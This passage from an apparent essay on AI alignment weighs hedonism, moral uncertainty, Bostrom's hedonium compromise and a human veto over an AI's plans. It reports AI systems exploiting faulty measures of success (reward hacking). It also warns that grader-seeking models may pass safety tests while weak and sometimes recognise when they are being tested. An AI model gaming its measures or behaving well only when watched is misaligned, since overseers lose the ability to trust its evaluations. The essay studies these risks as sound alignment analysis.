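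In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is more reassuring, arguing that language models absorb human values from human writing and take their goals from users' prompts, so they lack the drives behind most disaster scenarios. But he accepts that AI systems exploit faulty measures, and compares this to teachers who teach to the test. The o3 results suggest that absorbing human values is not enough to prevent such exploitation. None of the models was trying to take over the universe, and a grader's approval is not pleasure. Still, an AI that aimed at pleasure would have to measure it, and training could teach it to care about the measurement instead.

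### Acting on a mistaken theory

An AI could measure exactly what its designers meant by pleasure and still fail if they had the wrong theory of pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines whether language agents, AI systems built around language models, have any pleasure. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling or a hedonic tone, they probably have none. If pleasure is an attitude, an agent with the right desires might have it.

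Suppose an AI that aims only at pleasure accepts an attitude theory of pleasure and replaces humanity with machines that want things and believe they have them, but feel nothing. If pleasure is a felt quality, the universe will then contain no pleasure. Aiming at several goods makes such a mistake less damaging. If the AI had also preserved friendship and knowledge, and these were good in themselves, something of value would remain even though its theory of pleasure was false.

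The designers could also be wrong about hedonism itself. People can correct either mistake only if they survive, so even a confident hedonist has a reason to wait. If the universe will remain usable for a billion years, spending a thousand years on further inquiry would reduce the pleasure he hopes for by about a millionth. That loss is small unless waiting makes him likely to lose the opportunity altogether.

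### Compromise, uncertainty and a human veto

Bostrom considers an AI instructed to work out what is morally right and do it. If the right theory is that everyone should maximize the balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI would turn the accessible universe into hedonium. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström adds that this could happen without that instruction if every sufficiently intelligent machine discovered the true morality and acted on it.

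Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and convert the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a more general version, in which people preserve Earth and its surroundings and optimize everything else for some conception of moral value. They argue that neither side would give up much, since life on Earth has so far sent only five probes towards the stars. They call the case strong but not definitive. Those who want to maximize value will object to any preserve, and those who value untouched nature to converting the rest.

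In a 2014 post, Häggström raises the hedonist's objection to Bostrom's compromise. The other galaxies will be full of hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For anyone who adds up pleasure, this is an enormous loss, however much pleasure there is elsewhere. It looks small in Bostrom's compromise because he measures it as a fraction of the whole. Häggström admits he would be inclined to keep the preserve too, but doubts that this is consistent with taking morality very seriously.

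Designers who are unsure about hedonism have another reason to keep the preserve, provided they don't let the theory with the largest numbers settle the choice. Suppose they give hedonism a probability of 0.9, and give 0.1 to a theory on which human civilization is what matters. They score each outcome from 0 to 100 by each theory's standards. Hedonium everywhere scores 100 on hedonism and 0 on the rival, so its expected score is 90. With the preserve, the scores might be almost 100 and 60, for an expected score of almost 96. But if the designers simply count happy beings, 10⁴⁵ outweighs 10²⁴ even if they give hedonism only one chance in a billion of being true, so their uncertainty doesn't protect people.

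People who want hedonium and people who want to keep the Earth can bargain without a common scale. Each side can accept a division that gives it most of what it wants. Forethought considers trade and compromise between people with different values the most likely route to a nearly ideal future, though only under the right conditions. Both sides would have to reach an agreement before either had an AI that could take everything, and they would need to have kept their acquired values. If the designers applied the origin test first, everyone would bargain for their own pleasure, and nobody would ask to preserve friendship or the Earth for its own sake.

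A simpler safeguard is to let people inspect the AI's plan and veto it. This should work well if the AI openly proposes hedonium, because most people would refuse. It is less reliable if the AI's measure of pleasure is faulty. *Magical Categories* points out that an AI that pursues smiles will behave well while it is weak, because it can then get them only by pleasing its programmers. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pursues its grader's approval may do well on safety tests for the same reason, and they found that models sometimes recognized when they were being tested. The people with the veto would therefore need evidence that the AI could not shape to please them.

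A veto does least to correct a mistaken theory, because the people who hold the veto may share the designers' theory. They may also reject a future that is actually better, as Yudkowsky's example of the abolitionists suggests. But if they wrongly veto hedonium, later generations can still choose it, whereas nobody would be left to reverse a wrong approval.
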